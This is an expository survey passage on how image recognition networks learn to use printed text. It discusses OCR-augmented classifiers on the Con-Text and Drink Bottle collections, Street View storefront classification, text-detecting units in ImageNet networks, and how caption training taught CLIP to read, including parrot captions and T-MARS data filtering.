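The size of the gain should be treated with caution. The OCR system had learned to read from other pictures, and the word representations came from large amounts of text, so the combined network used information that a few thousand photographs of drinks could not have provided. If the OCR system worked from larger copies of the photographs, as such systems often do, the letters were also sharper. The extra words also don't account for all of the improvement. On Con-Text pictures without any recognized words, the combined network scored 71.7, against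 65.8 for the image-only network. Bai and colleagues suggest that this came from training the network on three classification tasks at once. Part of the much larger gain on pictures with words, from 52.8 to 79.0, may have the same cause.

The Pepsi score of 98.1 is even harder to interpret, because a network can earn it by using the colour, the round logo or the letters. The Coca-Cola result is slightly easier to interpret, because the image-only network scored 94.8 where the OCR system's words were of little use, perhaps because of the flowing script. The network probably didn't depend on identifying ordinary printed words, but it may well have recognized the script as a familiar shape.

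Mafla, Dey and colleagues remark in *Fine-grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (2020) that even people couldn't classify a selection of these photographs without reading, but they report no test with people. Reading is surely necessary for some bottles, but it's doubtful that it is for Con-Text as a whole, because the image-only network did better on pictures without recognized words (65.8) than on pictures with them (52.8). This comparison is imperfect, since the two sets contain different mixtures of businesses and the OCR system must have missed some signs. Still, many theatres and bookshops can be recognized by their appearance, and the image-only network scored over 85 on both categories when it trained on all the pictures.

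### How much the words add to stronger networks

In a later system, Bai and colleagues represented words by their meaning, using a table in which "coke" and "pepsi" are close together because people write about them in similar ways. Mafla and colleagues argue that this is the wrong kind of similarity for a system that has to tell the two apart. Such tables also lack many brand names, and a small OCR error can turn a word into an unrelated one.

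The researchers replaced the table of word meanings with a code for spelling. It divides a word into halves, thirds, quarters and fifths and records which letters and common letter pairs occur in each part, using 604 yes-or-no entries. Words with similar spellings get similar codes, so one wrong letter has a limited effect. On pictures in which words were recognized, this code alone scored 49.2 for shopfronts and 52.4 for drinks, compared with 45.1 and 51.9 for the best word-meaning tables. When the researchers used a more elaborate statistical method to summarize all the codes in a picture, the scores rose to 63.9 and 62.4, about the same as those of an image-only network.

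The comparison is imperfect because the spelling codes came from a different text recognizer. *Multi Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene Text Based Fine Grained Image Classification*, a later paper from the same group, reports 55.6 and 55.2 with Google's OCR service and an ordinary table of word representations, which beats the plain spelling code. But that table builds a word's representation partly from fragments of its spelling, so it doesn't rely on meaning alone. For telling apart a fixed set of drinks, identifying the word reliably seems to matter more than knowing what it means.

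The meaning of the text matters more when the bottle's label doesn't name the category. *Knowledge Mining with Scene Text for Fine-Grained Recognition* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Leninade, a Soviet-themed lemonade soda. Even if a network identifies every letter of "Leninade", the letters alone don't show that the drink is a soda. The paper's system therefore passes the recognized words to KnowBert, a language model that can draw on facts from Wikipedia.

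Image networks improved at the same time, which raises the question of whether the better ones had begun to use the words by themselves. If so, words from an OCR system should have added less and less. These are the scores (mean average precision, in per cent) on all test pictures:

| Work and image network | Con-Text, image only | Con-Text, with words | Drink Bottle, image only | Drink Bottle, with words |
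|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, GoogLeNet | 61.3 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| Mafla and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 63.7 | 80.2 | 66.6 | 77.4 |
| *Multi Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene Text Based Fine Grained Image Classification*, ResNet-152 and an object detector | 72.9 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, vision transformer | 79.2 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 85.3 |

The gain on Con-Text fell from 18.3 points to 10.3, but a network that already scores 79 has less room to improve than one that scores 61. Adding the words closed between 45% and 50% of the gap to a perfect score on Con-Text in all four systems, and between 20% and 32% on the drinks, with no steady trend. These results don't suggest that the stronger image networks had already learned the information the words provide. They don't rule it out either, because the OCR and language components also improved, which may have kept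 these percentages from falling.

Wang and colleagues believe that their vision transformer picked up text from the pictures. When they added recognized words through GloVe, the word-meaning table that Bai and colleagues had used, the transformer's score changed by less than one point on both collections, while ResNet-152, a convolutional network, gained about three. The transformer's attention maps, which indicate the parts of a picture that the network draws on, highlight lettering as well as objects.

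An attention map can't show what information the network takes from a region. The transformer may have used the lettering as evidence that there was a shop sign, or recognized a few common names by their shape. The small effect of GloVe is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the transformer's score on Con-Text rose from 79.2 to 86.5 when the researchers passed the words through BERT, an ordinary language model. The words therefore contained information that the transformer hadn't used. It could still have identified some words without having learned what they implied, as with Leninade.

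Comparisons across these papers need some care. Without text input, ResNet-152 scored 63.7 on Con-Text for Mafla and colleagues and 71.0 for Wang and colleagues, so differences in training alone can account for about seven points. The image networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which may have included some of the test pictures.

*MCFNet* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports plain accuracy on the same collections. Its five image-only networks reached 86.0% to 87.6% on the drinks, and the combined system reached 92.2%. If the 20 kinds of bottle were identical except for their text, a network that couldn't read would not exceed 5%. So either the drinks differ in much more than their text or the image networks use the lettering, and probably both are true.

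Their words-only results are harder to believe. Language models that received only text reached 86.3% to 88.2% on Con-Text, although Bai and colleagues' OCR system had found words in fewer than half of the pictures. Better OCR would find words in more of them, but a language model would still have no text to use when a shopfront has no visible sign. Qiao and colleagues also divide Con-Text into three parts that add up to 24,496 pictures, 241 more than the collection contains. These scores are a poor basis for judging how much the words contribute.

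### Supermarket packages

Groceries are a harder test than the drinks because the task is to identify the exact product, and a company may sell six flavours in nearly the same box. Maminta and Atienza tested 190 caption-trained models, without further training, on 12,944 front views of 409 products. The best model put the correct description among its first five choices for 94.5% of the pictures, but put it first for only 77.0%. They conclude that such models group similar products well but have trouble ranking them within a group.

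We would expect this pattern from a recognizer that can't make out the word that distinguishes one flavour from another, but the score alone can't establish that cause. By the formula given earlier, a model that ignored text and recognized everything else would also score 77% if about 29% of the pictures belonged to groups of five look-alikes. A model that read most labels correctly and made unrelated mistakes could get the same score. The descriptions may also have contributed. A language model had shortened them to fit the models' limits, with instructions to prioritize visible attributes such as colour, shape, brand and size, so they may not always have included the distinguishing word.

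*What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval* also gives some reason to doubt that network size or legible print is enough to identify a product. A mid-sized vision transformer ranked the correct product first for 44.3% of the pictures after training on CLIP's original data, and the same architecture did so for 60.8% after training on a more carefully filtered collection. The difference therefore came from what the network had learned to do with the pictures.

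Newer systems that answer in sentences make similar mistakes. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested how well vision-language models describe packaged products in photographs of varying quality. A pack of Sprite was described as a blue 12-pack of Pepsi Zero Sugar, and a can of Great Value kidney beans as Honeysuckle Hill turkey chili. As the second answer shows, a fluent, specific description doesn't prove that a model has read the label.

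More text on the package didn't necessarily help. A text panel in the picture, presumably the side with the ingredients or instructions, lowered the odds of a correct identification by 43.5%. If a model would otherwise identify a product 80% of the time, that rate would fall to about 69%. Most of the words on a package don't name the product, and a side covered with small print may show neither the name nor the familiar design of the front.

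The strongest current models do much better on clear pictures. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) simulated shop shelves on which each product had a letter, and asked models for the letter of a named product. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash answered correctly for 93% to 94% of the front views and 85% to 92% of the perspective views. Two small open models scored 25% and 58% on the front views.

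A model that recognizes a product by its appearance could find it without reading anything, although the researchers call this task label reading. On simplified packages that carried the printed product name, the small models found the right one on 88% and 82% of the shelves, so they could evidently use plain print. They failed on real packaging, and the cause may have been the lettering, the clutter or the size of the words. A similar test of the large models with invented brands would show how much of their 94% comes from reading rather than familiarity with the packages.

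### When a recognizer ought to read

Whether a recognizer should read depends on what the words in its images indicate. Two boxes of the same medicine may differ only in whether they say 5 mg or 50 mg. A recognizer that sorts them by colour and layout will identify the drug but not the dose, and these errors may barely lower its average accuracy across a whole pharmacy. In this case, the harm from a wrong dose is a better reason to make the recognizer read than the small reduction in average loss.

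In other cases, reading can make a recognizer worse. In Karaoglu and colleagues' experiment, adding recognized words lowered the score for one of the eight categories, cars. The most prominent text on a car is its number plate, and each plate is different, so learning to associate particular plates with cars doesn't help a system recognize the next car. A better system would learn that a string of this form on a plate of this shape indicates a car, whatever the characters are, and text detection is nearly enough for that.

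*Label or Message* draws a related distinction between text that identifies the thing it is printed on and text that the thing merely carries. "Taxi" on a car door is a label. The words on a page of a book are a message, and they would mean the same on a screen. To find out which words are useful for recognition, the researchers measured how widely each word was spread over different kinds of object, with the formula

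H(word) = −Σ P(object | word) log P(object | word)

This quantity, the entropy, is low if the word occurs on only a few kinds of object and high if it occurs on many. "Hotel" and "restaurant" had some of the lowest values, since they appeared mostly on buildings and houses. "Red", "go" and "look" had the highest, so finding one of them on an object helps very little in identifying the object.

Words that don't label an object can still help identify it, though. "Pale" had one of the lowest values because it appears mostly on bottles and beer, although it doesn't name either. "Novel" and "author" are usually part of a message, yet they are good evidence that the object is a book or a poster. A recognizer therefore has to learn how strongly each word indicates a particular object, rather than relying on labels and ignoring messages. This is possible for common words but much harder for words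 it has rarely or never seen.

Users can also want different answers from the same picture, especially when the label contradicts the object. If someone refills a root beer bottle with water, a shop's stock system should probably still identify it as root beer, but a person who asks what is in the bottle should get a different answer.

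## What networks trained only on category labels learn about text

The best evidence that category labels alone can teach a network to use particular words comes from the storefront classifier mentioned earlier. In *Ontological Supervision for Fine Grained Classification of Street View Storefronts*, Movshovitz-Attias, Yu and colleagues (2015) trained a network to identify the type of a business from a Google Street View picture of its front. The network received category labels but no transcriptions of the signs.

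### Shopfronts from Street View

The collection contained 1.3 million crops of business fronts and 208 categories. The categories were nested, so most fronts had several labels. An Italian restaurant, for example, was also labeled "restaurant" and "food & drink". The network was GoogLeNet, which Bai and colleagues later used for drinks and shopfronts. It first learned ImageNet's categories, then trained on 1.2 million of the crops, leaving 100,000 for testing. It processed each crop at 220 by 220 pixels and gave every label its own probability, so the probabilities for one picture could add up to more than 1.

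To keep the test businesses out of the training set, the researchers divided the map into large tiles for training and small tiles for testing, with 100 metres between neighbouring tiles. This separates individual buildings, but the same chain can still appear in both sets. A McDonald's in a test tile has much the same sign as the ones in the training tiles.

The network's first choice was one of the correct labels for 69% of the test pictures, and at least one of its top five was correct for 83%. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues call this human-level accuracy, based on two studies of people doing a similar task. In the first, two operators labelled each of 73,272 pictures and agreed on 69% of them. In the second, three or four people labelled each of 20,000 pictures, and their average agreement was 78%.

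The comparison is rough. The operators chose from 13 options and had full-resolution pictures, while the network chose from 208 labels and had small ones. But the network also got credit for very general answers, such as "food & drink" for a sushi restaurant. Agreement can also be lower than accuracy. If two people are each right 83% of the time, independently, and never make the same mistake, they agree on about 69% of the pictures (0.83 × 0.83). So the operators may have been much more accurate than the network.

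### Blurring the signs

The network correctly classified a picture of a dental centre that didn't look like one. The researchers thought nobody could have identified it without reading the sign. They blurred the most informative word by hand in this picture and four others, then ran the network again.

When the word "Dental" was legible, the network gave "dentist" a probability of 0.945. Without it, the top labels were "health & beauty" (0.935) and "beauty" (0.925), followed by "cosmetics" and "beauty salon" (0.713). "Dentist" dropped out of the top five, so its probability was at most 0.527.

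Blurring "Auto" in the image of the car dealer had much less effect. The network still gave "automotive" a probability of 0.996 and "store" 0.995. The more specific label "vehicle dealer", originally at 0.998, dropped out of the top five, but the fifth label was at 0.985, so the probability of "vehicle dealer" may have fallen only slightly.

Without the word "Nail", the network labeled the nail salon a beauty salon (0.799). This is a more general description of the same business, whereas the dentist's new label was for a different kind of business. Without the words "Liquor store", the probability of "liquor store" fell from 1.00 (rounded) to 0.305 or less, and the top label became "restaurant" (0.667). The network still labeled the McDonald's a fast food restaurant (0.862) without its name, presumably because the rest of the front is distinctive enough.

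Finally, the researchers made an artificial picture that contained only the word "Pharmacy". The network gave "pharmacy" a probability of 0.969, and the other four labels in its top five ("health & beauty", "shopping", "store" and "health") also fit a pharmacy.

Text detection can't easily explain these results, because a network that responds to all words alike would be no more likely to label a picture of the word "Pharmacy" as a pharmacy than as a bakery. The results support word-shape recognition, in which the network has learned to associate certain familiar patterns with certain businesses. They also fit reading for meaning in the limited way that the traveller in Tbilisi reads the pharmacy sign, since the printed word leads to the same label as a photograph of the shop. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues also compare the network to such a traveller.

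The test provides no evidence that the network reads by spelling. Showing that would require testing "Pharmacy" in unfamiliar typefaces and comparing it with misspellings such as "Pharmocy". Even the claim that the network recognizes word shapes would be stronger with a control picture with "Hardware" in the same lettering. The paper also concludes that the network learned text patterns in several languages, but the words in the blurring test are all English, apart from the name McDonald's.

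The main weakness is that the researchers picked the five photographs by hand. Some answers changed a lot and others hardly at all, and five examples can't show which outcome is more common. A better test would blur all the text in the 100,000 test pictures and, as a control, blur patches of the same size elsewhere. The difference in accuracy would show how much the network relied on text.

The paper also compared GoogLeNet with AlexNet, an older and shallower network, on a simpler task with 13 categories. Each network was set so that 90% of its answers for a category were right. GoogLeNet found 51% of the pharmacies and AlexNet 21%, but they found 88% and 85% of the gas stations. Gas stations are easy to recognize by their shape, while recognizing pharmacies depends more on their signs, so GoogLeNet may have been better at using the signs, or just at using small details of any kind.

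### How the training pictures were selected

The network never received transcriptions, but the researchers used them to build the collection. Operators first marked the business fronts in Street View panoramas from cities in Europe, Australia and the Americas. OCR software then transcribed the text it found in each crop. The researchers matched a crop to a known business if it was within about a city block of the business and enough of the transcribed text agreed with the business's record, which could include its name, phone number and opening hours. This produced 3 million matches, and the researchers kept the 1.3 million that had usable category labels.

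A shop without a sign, or with a sign that the software couldn't transcribe, was unlikely to be in this collection. The pictures therefore contained more legible text than a random sample of shopfronts would. The text was also more likely to belong to the right business, because the matching step would tend to exclude pictures like the paper's example of a gas station where the only visible text belongs to a Burger King behind it. Business names often include the trade, as in "Smith Dental", so the selection probably also favoured informative signs.

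This selection made the network more likely to learn words, because words predicted the label more reliably than they would on an ordinary street. It also made the test easier for a network that used words, because the test pictures were selected the same way. The 69% accuracy may therefore not hold for a random sample of shopfronts. The "Pharmacy" result is less affected, since it shows only that a network can learn to use a word without transcriptions.

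Selection may also help explain why this network apparently used signs so much better than the image-only networks of the previous section. The amount of data is another likely reason. Even a small category such as laundry services had 13,000 pictures, while Con-Text has about 870 per category. A network trained only on category labels needs many examples of a pattern of strokes to learn that it goes with laundries.

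### Text detectors in ImageNet networks

Telling words apart helps a network less in the ImageNet contest than on the storefront collection, because most ImageNet categories are animals and objects that look different from one another. Yosinski and colleagues nonetheless found text detectors in an ImageNet network in 2015. The first of their two tools showed the activations of a whole layer live while someone held things in front of a webcam. The text channels kept responding as the researchers moved the writing around, so the response didn't depend on the writing being in one position in the picture.

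The second tool created a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. If a(x) is the unit's activation for picture x, and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, the program searches for

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

by repeatedly making small changes to the pixels. Without the penalty, the result tends to be a meaningless pattern that happens to activate the unit. With it, the pictures often contain recognizable parts of objects.

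Earlier, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found a text feature in the third layer of an ImageNet network and grouped it with textures such as mesh. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, also from 2013, describes a network trained first on ImageNet and then on 20 kinds of object, such as bicycles, bottles and sheep. The researchers ran each unit on about 10 million image regions and looked at the regions that activated it most. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded most strongly to text.

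These units are surprising because ImageNet has no category for text, and the later units of a network trained on it mostly correspond to its categories. ImageNet has many animal categories, for example, and *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) counted 15 units for dogs among the 256 in one such layer, plus several for parts of dogs.

The list of 1,000 categories makes Yosinski and colleagues' explanation, that text is useful partial information, more plausible. It includes "menu", "web site", "comic book", "crossword puzzle", "book jacket" and "street sign", and pictures of these things are full of writing. A unit that detects writing helps the network favor these categories over hundreds of animals without identifying any words. Detecting text could also help if watermarks happen to accompany certain categories. But the researchers didn't test the explanation, for example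 by disabling the text units and checking which categories the network then recognized less accurately.

Some indirect support comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared networks trained on different tasks and found almost no colour-detecting units in one trained on colourless pictures. They hypothesize that a network develops units for concepts it needs for its task. If so, text units appear because detecting text helps with ImageNet's categories, but the categories may require nothing more than detection.

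### Why a text detector is weaker evidence than a response to one word

A text detector can help a network recognize a menu but can't help it tell root beer from birch beer. To choose between categories, a network computes a score for each one. Let a be the activation of a text detector, w the weight that connects it to category c, and r the contribution of everything else in the picture:

score(c) = w(c) × a + r(c)

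If two bottles differ only in their words, everything else about them gives the same r. If the detector responds equally to all words, a is the same too, and every category gets the same score for both bottles, however large the weights are. A unit that responds to "root" but not to "birch" gives the two pictures different values of a, and training can use that difference.

A unit that responds strongly to text may have little effect on the network's answer. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture of a car and recorded the activity of the strongest feature in the fifth layer and the probability of the correct category. The feature responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability most. Someone who looked only at that feature could easily have concluded that the network identified the car by its lettering.

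A network can tell words apart even if it has no unit for any particular word, because units that each respond to curves, corners or strokes can distinguish words in combination. According to *General object-based features account for letter perception*, the features a network learns for recognizing objects largely account for how similar letters look to people, without any training on letters. An ImageNet network may therefore have much of what it needs to tell an O from a K, even though nothing in its training links either letter to a word.

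Bau and colleagues showed that single units can reveal little about the information in a layer. They applied a random rotation, which mixes the units without losing information, to a 256-unit layer of a network trained on scenes. The number of different concepts that had their own unit fell by 80%, although the rotated layer could support exactly the same classifications. If a text unit disappeared in such a rotation, the information about text would still be in the layer.

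Comparing a network's responses to different words across a whole layer is a better way to find out whether it distinguishes them. Agrawal and Dehaene did this with 49 pairs of letters, using a network they had trained to recognize French words and illiterate copies trained only on ImageNet. The illiterate copies also responded differently to different letter pairs, but the differences were larger in the network trained on words, from the third of its four main layers onward.

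### Later attempts to count text units

The observations from 2013 to 2015 came from early convolutional networks, and the researchers mostly identified units by eye. Later projects tried to identify units systematically, which should have made it possible to count the text units in an ImageNet network.

Bau and colleagues' method tests every unit against a collection of pictures in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials to objects and scenes. For unit k, the program marks the areas M where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares them with the areas L that people have labelled with concept c:

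IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

This score is the area the two share divided by the area either covers, with each area summed over the pictures before dividing. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. The paper reports detectors for dogs, trains, plants and many other things, but none for text. It also notes that a unit won't score well if its concept is missing from the collection, so the lack of text detectors is only weak evidence that text units don't exist.

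The method can be ambiguous even when the collection includes the right concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the method's labels with people's descriptions. For one unit in a scene network, people wrote "windows" while the program chose "chequered". Rows of print are also a repetitive, high-contrast pattern, so the program could likewise give a texture label to a unit that people describe as a text detector.

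*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that describes units without the fixed list. MILAN collects the 15 pictures that activate a unit most strongly, marks the active regions, and writes a short description of what they share. It searches for the description d that maximizes log p(d | E) − log p(d), which favors descriptions that are likely for these regions E but not for units in general. MILAN learned from people's descriptions of about 20,000 units, so it can use words such as "text" or "letters" wherever they seem to fit.

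### Adding words to the training pictures

The researchers used MILAN to examine a network whose training strongly favored learning words. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on ten ImageNet categories with 1,000 pictures each, and wrote the correct category name in the top-left corner of half the pictures. In the test pictures, they wrote a randomly chosen category name instead. The network's accuracy on these pictures was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without the misleading names.

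MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. One unit responded specifically to "airline" and "truck". Deleting 13 of the text units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting units in a similar order without selecting for text raised it by less than one point, so the text units caused some of the errors.

The drop in accuracy when the names were wrong suggests that the network could tell the names apart. Half the training pictures in every category had a name in the corner, so the presence of writing alone gave no clue to the category. The drop could instead have come from the names covering a small part of each picture. Even if the network did tell the names apart, it had only ten to learn, always in the same corner, and could have memorized their shapes. The 300 units are also hard to interpret without a count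 from the same network trained on the original pictures, since training on ordinary photographs produces some text units too.

A network trained only on category labels may not develop units for words, even when its pictures are full of text. *Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Image Classification* (2017) examined a network trained to sort scanned documents by type. Units in its fifth layer responded to particular arrangements of text, and the network had learned to distinguish handwriting from type without labels for either. The paper suggests that the network was roughly analysing the page layout. Layout can distinguish a letter from a form, so identifying words is less necessary for this task than for sorting shopfronts.

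A network does learn words if every category is a word, as in the retraining experiments described earlier. In *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025) retrained an ImageNet network to recognize 10,000 Finnish words in varying fonts, sizes and rotations. The network, whose vocabulary was ten times as large as Agrawal and Dehaene's, reached over 99% accuracy on separate test images.

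### Removing text from the training pictures

The most direct way to find out why ImageNet networks develop text units would be to remove the text from the training pictures and train the network again. No one seems to have published this experiment for a label-trained network, and the closest equivalent concerns faces. Other researchers had blurred the faces in ImageNet to protect people's privacy and trained 12 networks on the result. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compared these with networks trained on the original pictures. MILAN found 213 face units in the ordinary networks and 142 in those trained on blurred faces.

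Two-thirds as many face units appeared in networks that had hardly been able to learn from human faces. Some of these units responded mainly to female faces or Asian faces when the researchers tested them on unblurred pictures. Animal faces were still in the training set and may have been similar enough to produce such units, or the blurring may have missed some people.

Text units might likewise remain after text is removed, if they respond partly to other fine, regular patterns such as railings and keyboards. In that case, finding a text unit would not show that the network had learned it from text. If most text units disappeared, and the network got worse at recognizing menus and book jackets but not dogs, Yosinski and colleagues' explanation would have much better support. The experiment would also need a control in which the researchers blurred text-free patches of the same size, because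 blurring removes other details along with the letters.

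## Why training on captions teaches networks to read

A network trained on captions receives the words of each caption, which are often the same words that appear in the picture, whereas a network trained on category labels never receives the spelling of a category's name. Researchers have also trained networks on captioned pictures with and without text, a comparison that seems to be missing for label-trained networks.

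### A batch of four captions

Take a training batch of only four pictures: a bottle of root beer, a bottle of birch beer, a dog on a beach and a bridge at night. If the network recognizes everything except the lettering, the cosine similarities between pictures and captions might look like this:

| Picture | "root beer bottle" | "birch beer bottle" | "dog on a beach" | "bridge at night" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
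| Root beer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Birch beer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bridge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

CLIP's loss multiplies each similarity by an adjustable scale. With a scale of 20, 0.30 becomes 6 and 0.10 becomes 2. The dog's own caption gets a probability of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3e²) = 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The root beer's own caption gets only e⁶ / (2e⁶ + 2e²) = 0.49, for a loss of 0.71, because the network gives both beer captions the same similarity to the picture. Matching captions to pictures gives the same values here, so the loss for the batch is the average over the four pairs, 0.38.

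Now suppose the network starts to respond to the first letter on each label. Each bottle's similarity to its own caption rises to 0.35, and its similarity to the other beer's caption falls to 0.25. The loss for each bottle drops to 0.14 and the loss for the batch to 0.10. The weight changes that reduce the loss bring the network's representation of the printed word "birch" closer to its representation of the typed word. The caption therefore works as a partial transcription of the label, although nobody wrote it for that purpose.

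The reward for reading is larger in a real batch. If 1% of the 32,768 pictures in a CLIP batch are book covers, the batch contains about 328 of them. An ImageNet network that detects a lot of writing on a flat rectangle can correctly label it "book jacket". A caption-trained network that detects only this can give the correct caption a probability of about 1/328, a loss of 5.8, and reading the titles could remove nearly all of that loss. Memorizing the look of each cover doesn't help much, because new titles keep appearing.

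The loss doesn't require the network to read the whole title, though. One distinctive word is enough to match the image to its caption if no other caption in the batch contains that word, and word order rarely matters.

### What CLIP could read in 2021

Radford and colleagues tested how well CLIP had learned to read this way. CLIP chooses among candidate texts, so these tests are easier than transcription. Without further training, it identified 88.4% of the handwritten digits in a standard collection called MNIST, 51.0% of house numbers photographed from the street, and 90.0% of the words in IIIT5K, a collection of cropped word images. CLIP may have done poorly on house numbers because captions repeat names and titles much more often than door numbers.

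The researchers also turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of text and tested whether CLIP could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. It was right 67.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they trained a simple classifier on CLIP's representations of these pictures, accuracy rose to 80.5%. In many reviews, a single word such as "dull" or "superb" shows whether the review is favourable, so a model could get such a score without understanding whole sentences. OCR systems now transcribe entire pages, so these results matter mainly because CLIP achieved them without training on transcriptions.

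### Captions that copy the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat the words in their pictures. They ran OCR software on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, and found text in 54.6% of them. For each pair, they calculated the fraction of the caption's distinct words that also appeared in the picture. The caption "vintage wine" would score one half for a picture of a wine bottle with only "vintage" on its label.

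The researchers call any caption with a score above zero a parrot caption. They counted 664 million, which is 33% of the collection and 61% of the pictures with text. The paper's introduction puts the share at over 90%, which these counts don't support. Some of these captions may share only a word like "the" with the picture. Of all caption words, 15.4% also appeared exactly in the picture, or 30.5% counting near matches. The lower figure leaves out words the OCR software misspelled, and the higher one may include words that are similar by accident.

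LAION's makers filtered the collection with CLIP, discarding pairs whose image and caption had a cosine similarity below about 0.28. Lin and colleagues tested whether text in the images helped pairs pass. Images with text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions. This fell to 0.297 when the researchers painted over the text, but only to 0.326 when they painted over similarly shaped areas elsewhere. The text itself therefore added about 0.03, enough to lift a pair from 0.26 to just above the cutoff. CLIP had learned to use printed words, so filtering with it made images containing them more likely to enter the training data for later models.

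Captions that copy text from the picture are also common in collections that weren't filtered with CLIP. In CC12M, which was assembled with fixed rules, 37.1% of the pictures contain text, and 6.2% of caption words appear exactly in the picture. The 6.2% figure is less than half of LAION's rate, although the two collections differ in more than how they were filtered.

### Training with and without the text

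Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large subsets of LAION. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model picks one of 1,000 category names without having trained on ImageNet's labels. A convolutional model trained on 12 million pairs scored 36.0% when the pairs were chosen at random, 40.9% when none of the pictures contained text and 12.9% when all of them did. When the researchers tested the models on pictures of words on plain backgrounds, the models trained only on pictures with text gave the highest similarity between each picture and its word.

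Text in the pictures lowered accuracy only slightly when the captions didn't repeat it. The convolutional model reached 19.3% accuracy when trained on three million pictures that all contained text but whose captions shared no words with it, close to the 20.4% from a random selection. When every word of the caption also appeared in the picture, accuracy fell to 1.2%.

The 1.2% doesn't show that reading had displaced the recognition of objects. Pictures that contain their whole caption as text tend to be book covers, posters and slides, and many show no object that the caption names. A network can't learn what a goldfish looks like from the word "goldfish" on a plain cover, whether or not it learns to read.

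Selecting pairs by CLIP's similarity scores can make this worse. The researchers collected pairs whose similarity dropped by at least 0.3 when they painted over the text. These pairs had the highest average similarity of any selection in that comparison, 0.376, but a model trained on them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

For tests that involve reading, the researchers used BLIP, a related model that can also answer questions and write captions. They trained it on three million pairs and then trained it further on each task. All scores are in per cent:

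| Training pictures | Questions about objects and scenes | Questions about text in the picture | Finding ordinary photographs from captions | Finding photographs with text from captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 71.1 | 15.4 | 48.9 | 56.3 |
| Without text | 71.2 | 13.7 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| Only with text | 68.9 | 19.1 | 42.9 | 70.1 |
| Similarity falls by 0.3 or more without the text | 64.2 | 18.4 | 26.6 | 60.1 |

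Removing the pictures with text from the random mixture raised the score for finding ordinary photographs by about one point and lowered the score for finding photographs with text by over 24 points. Only the selections dominated by text seriously hurt performance on tasks that need no reading. The network trained on the most extreme of these was also worse at finding photographs with text than the one trained on the selection that only required text to be present.

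Finally, Lin and colleagues removed every picture in which the software had found text, filtered the rest for quality and trained a model on the remaining 107 million pairs. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, which had trained on 400 million pairs. The average similarity between a picture of a word and the word was 0.163, about half of CLIP's 0.317. Such averages are a crude measure of reading, since they don't show whether the picture of "birch" was closer to "birch" than to "bench". But the model evidently learned to recognize many kinds of object with much less exposure to print, which is good evidence that a caption-trained network doesn't have to read well to be a fairly good image recognizer.

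### Filtering out pictures that are only text

Removing every picture with text is wasteful if many of them also show something useful. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, looked through 500 pairs from LAION by hand to find out how many do:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text present | 46.7% |
| The picture, with unrelated text such as a website name | 9.8% |
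| Both the picture and its text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

The text in the picture matched the caption in about 40% of the pairs, but in nearly half of these the rest of the picture matched it too. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a wine bottle is captioned "vintage wine". A network that ignores the text on the label can still learn from this pair what a bottle of wine looks like.

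The filter that Maini and colleagues designed, T-MARS, works in four steps:

1. A text detector marks the areas that contain writing, without identifying any words.
2. The program fills these areas with the average colour of their surroundings.
3. An existing CLIP model computes the similarity between the altered picture and the original caption.
4. The program discards the half of the pairs with the lowest similarity. Training then uses the unaltered versions of the remaining pictures.

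With a training pool of 64 million pairs, a convolutional CLIP model reached 26.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet without this filter and 32.5% with it. Both models processed the same number of pictures, so the filtered model went through its smaller collection twice. Removing every picture whose text overlapped with the caption gave 29.1%. Keeping the half with the highest similarity before masking gave 25.7%, slightly worse than no filter, so the improvement came from masking the text rather than from discarding poor matches in general. On DataComp, a benchmark for comparing such filters, T-MARS raised accuracy from 17.6% to 33.0% with a pool of 128 million pairs, while filtering by CLIP similarity alone reached 27.3%.

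Removing pictures dominated by text improved object recognition. In the sample of 500, the filter discarded 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text in the picture matched the caption. But it also discarded 50 of the 96 pairs in which both the text and the rest of the picture matched.

Maini and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to measure how much each kind of pair helps. They added varying numbers of pairs to a fixed collection and computed

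utility = change in accuracy / millions of pairs added

on a test with ten ImageNet categories. Ordinary pictures had a utility of +0.23, pictures with unrelated words written on them +0.24, and pictures with their own titles written on them +0.27. If the network had relied on the printed title and neglected the object, the titled pictures should have been less useful than the plain ones, but they weren't.

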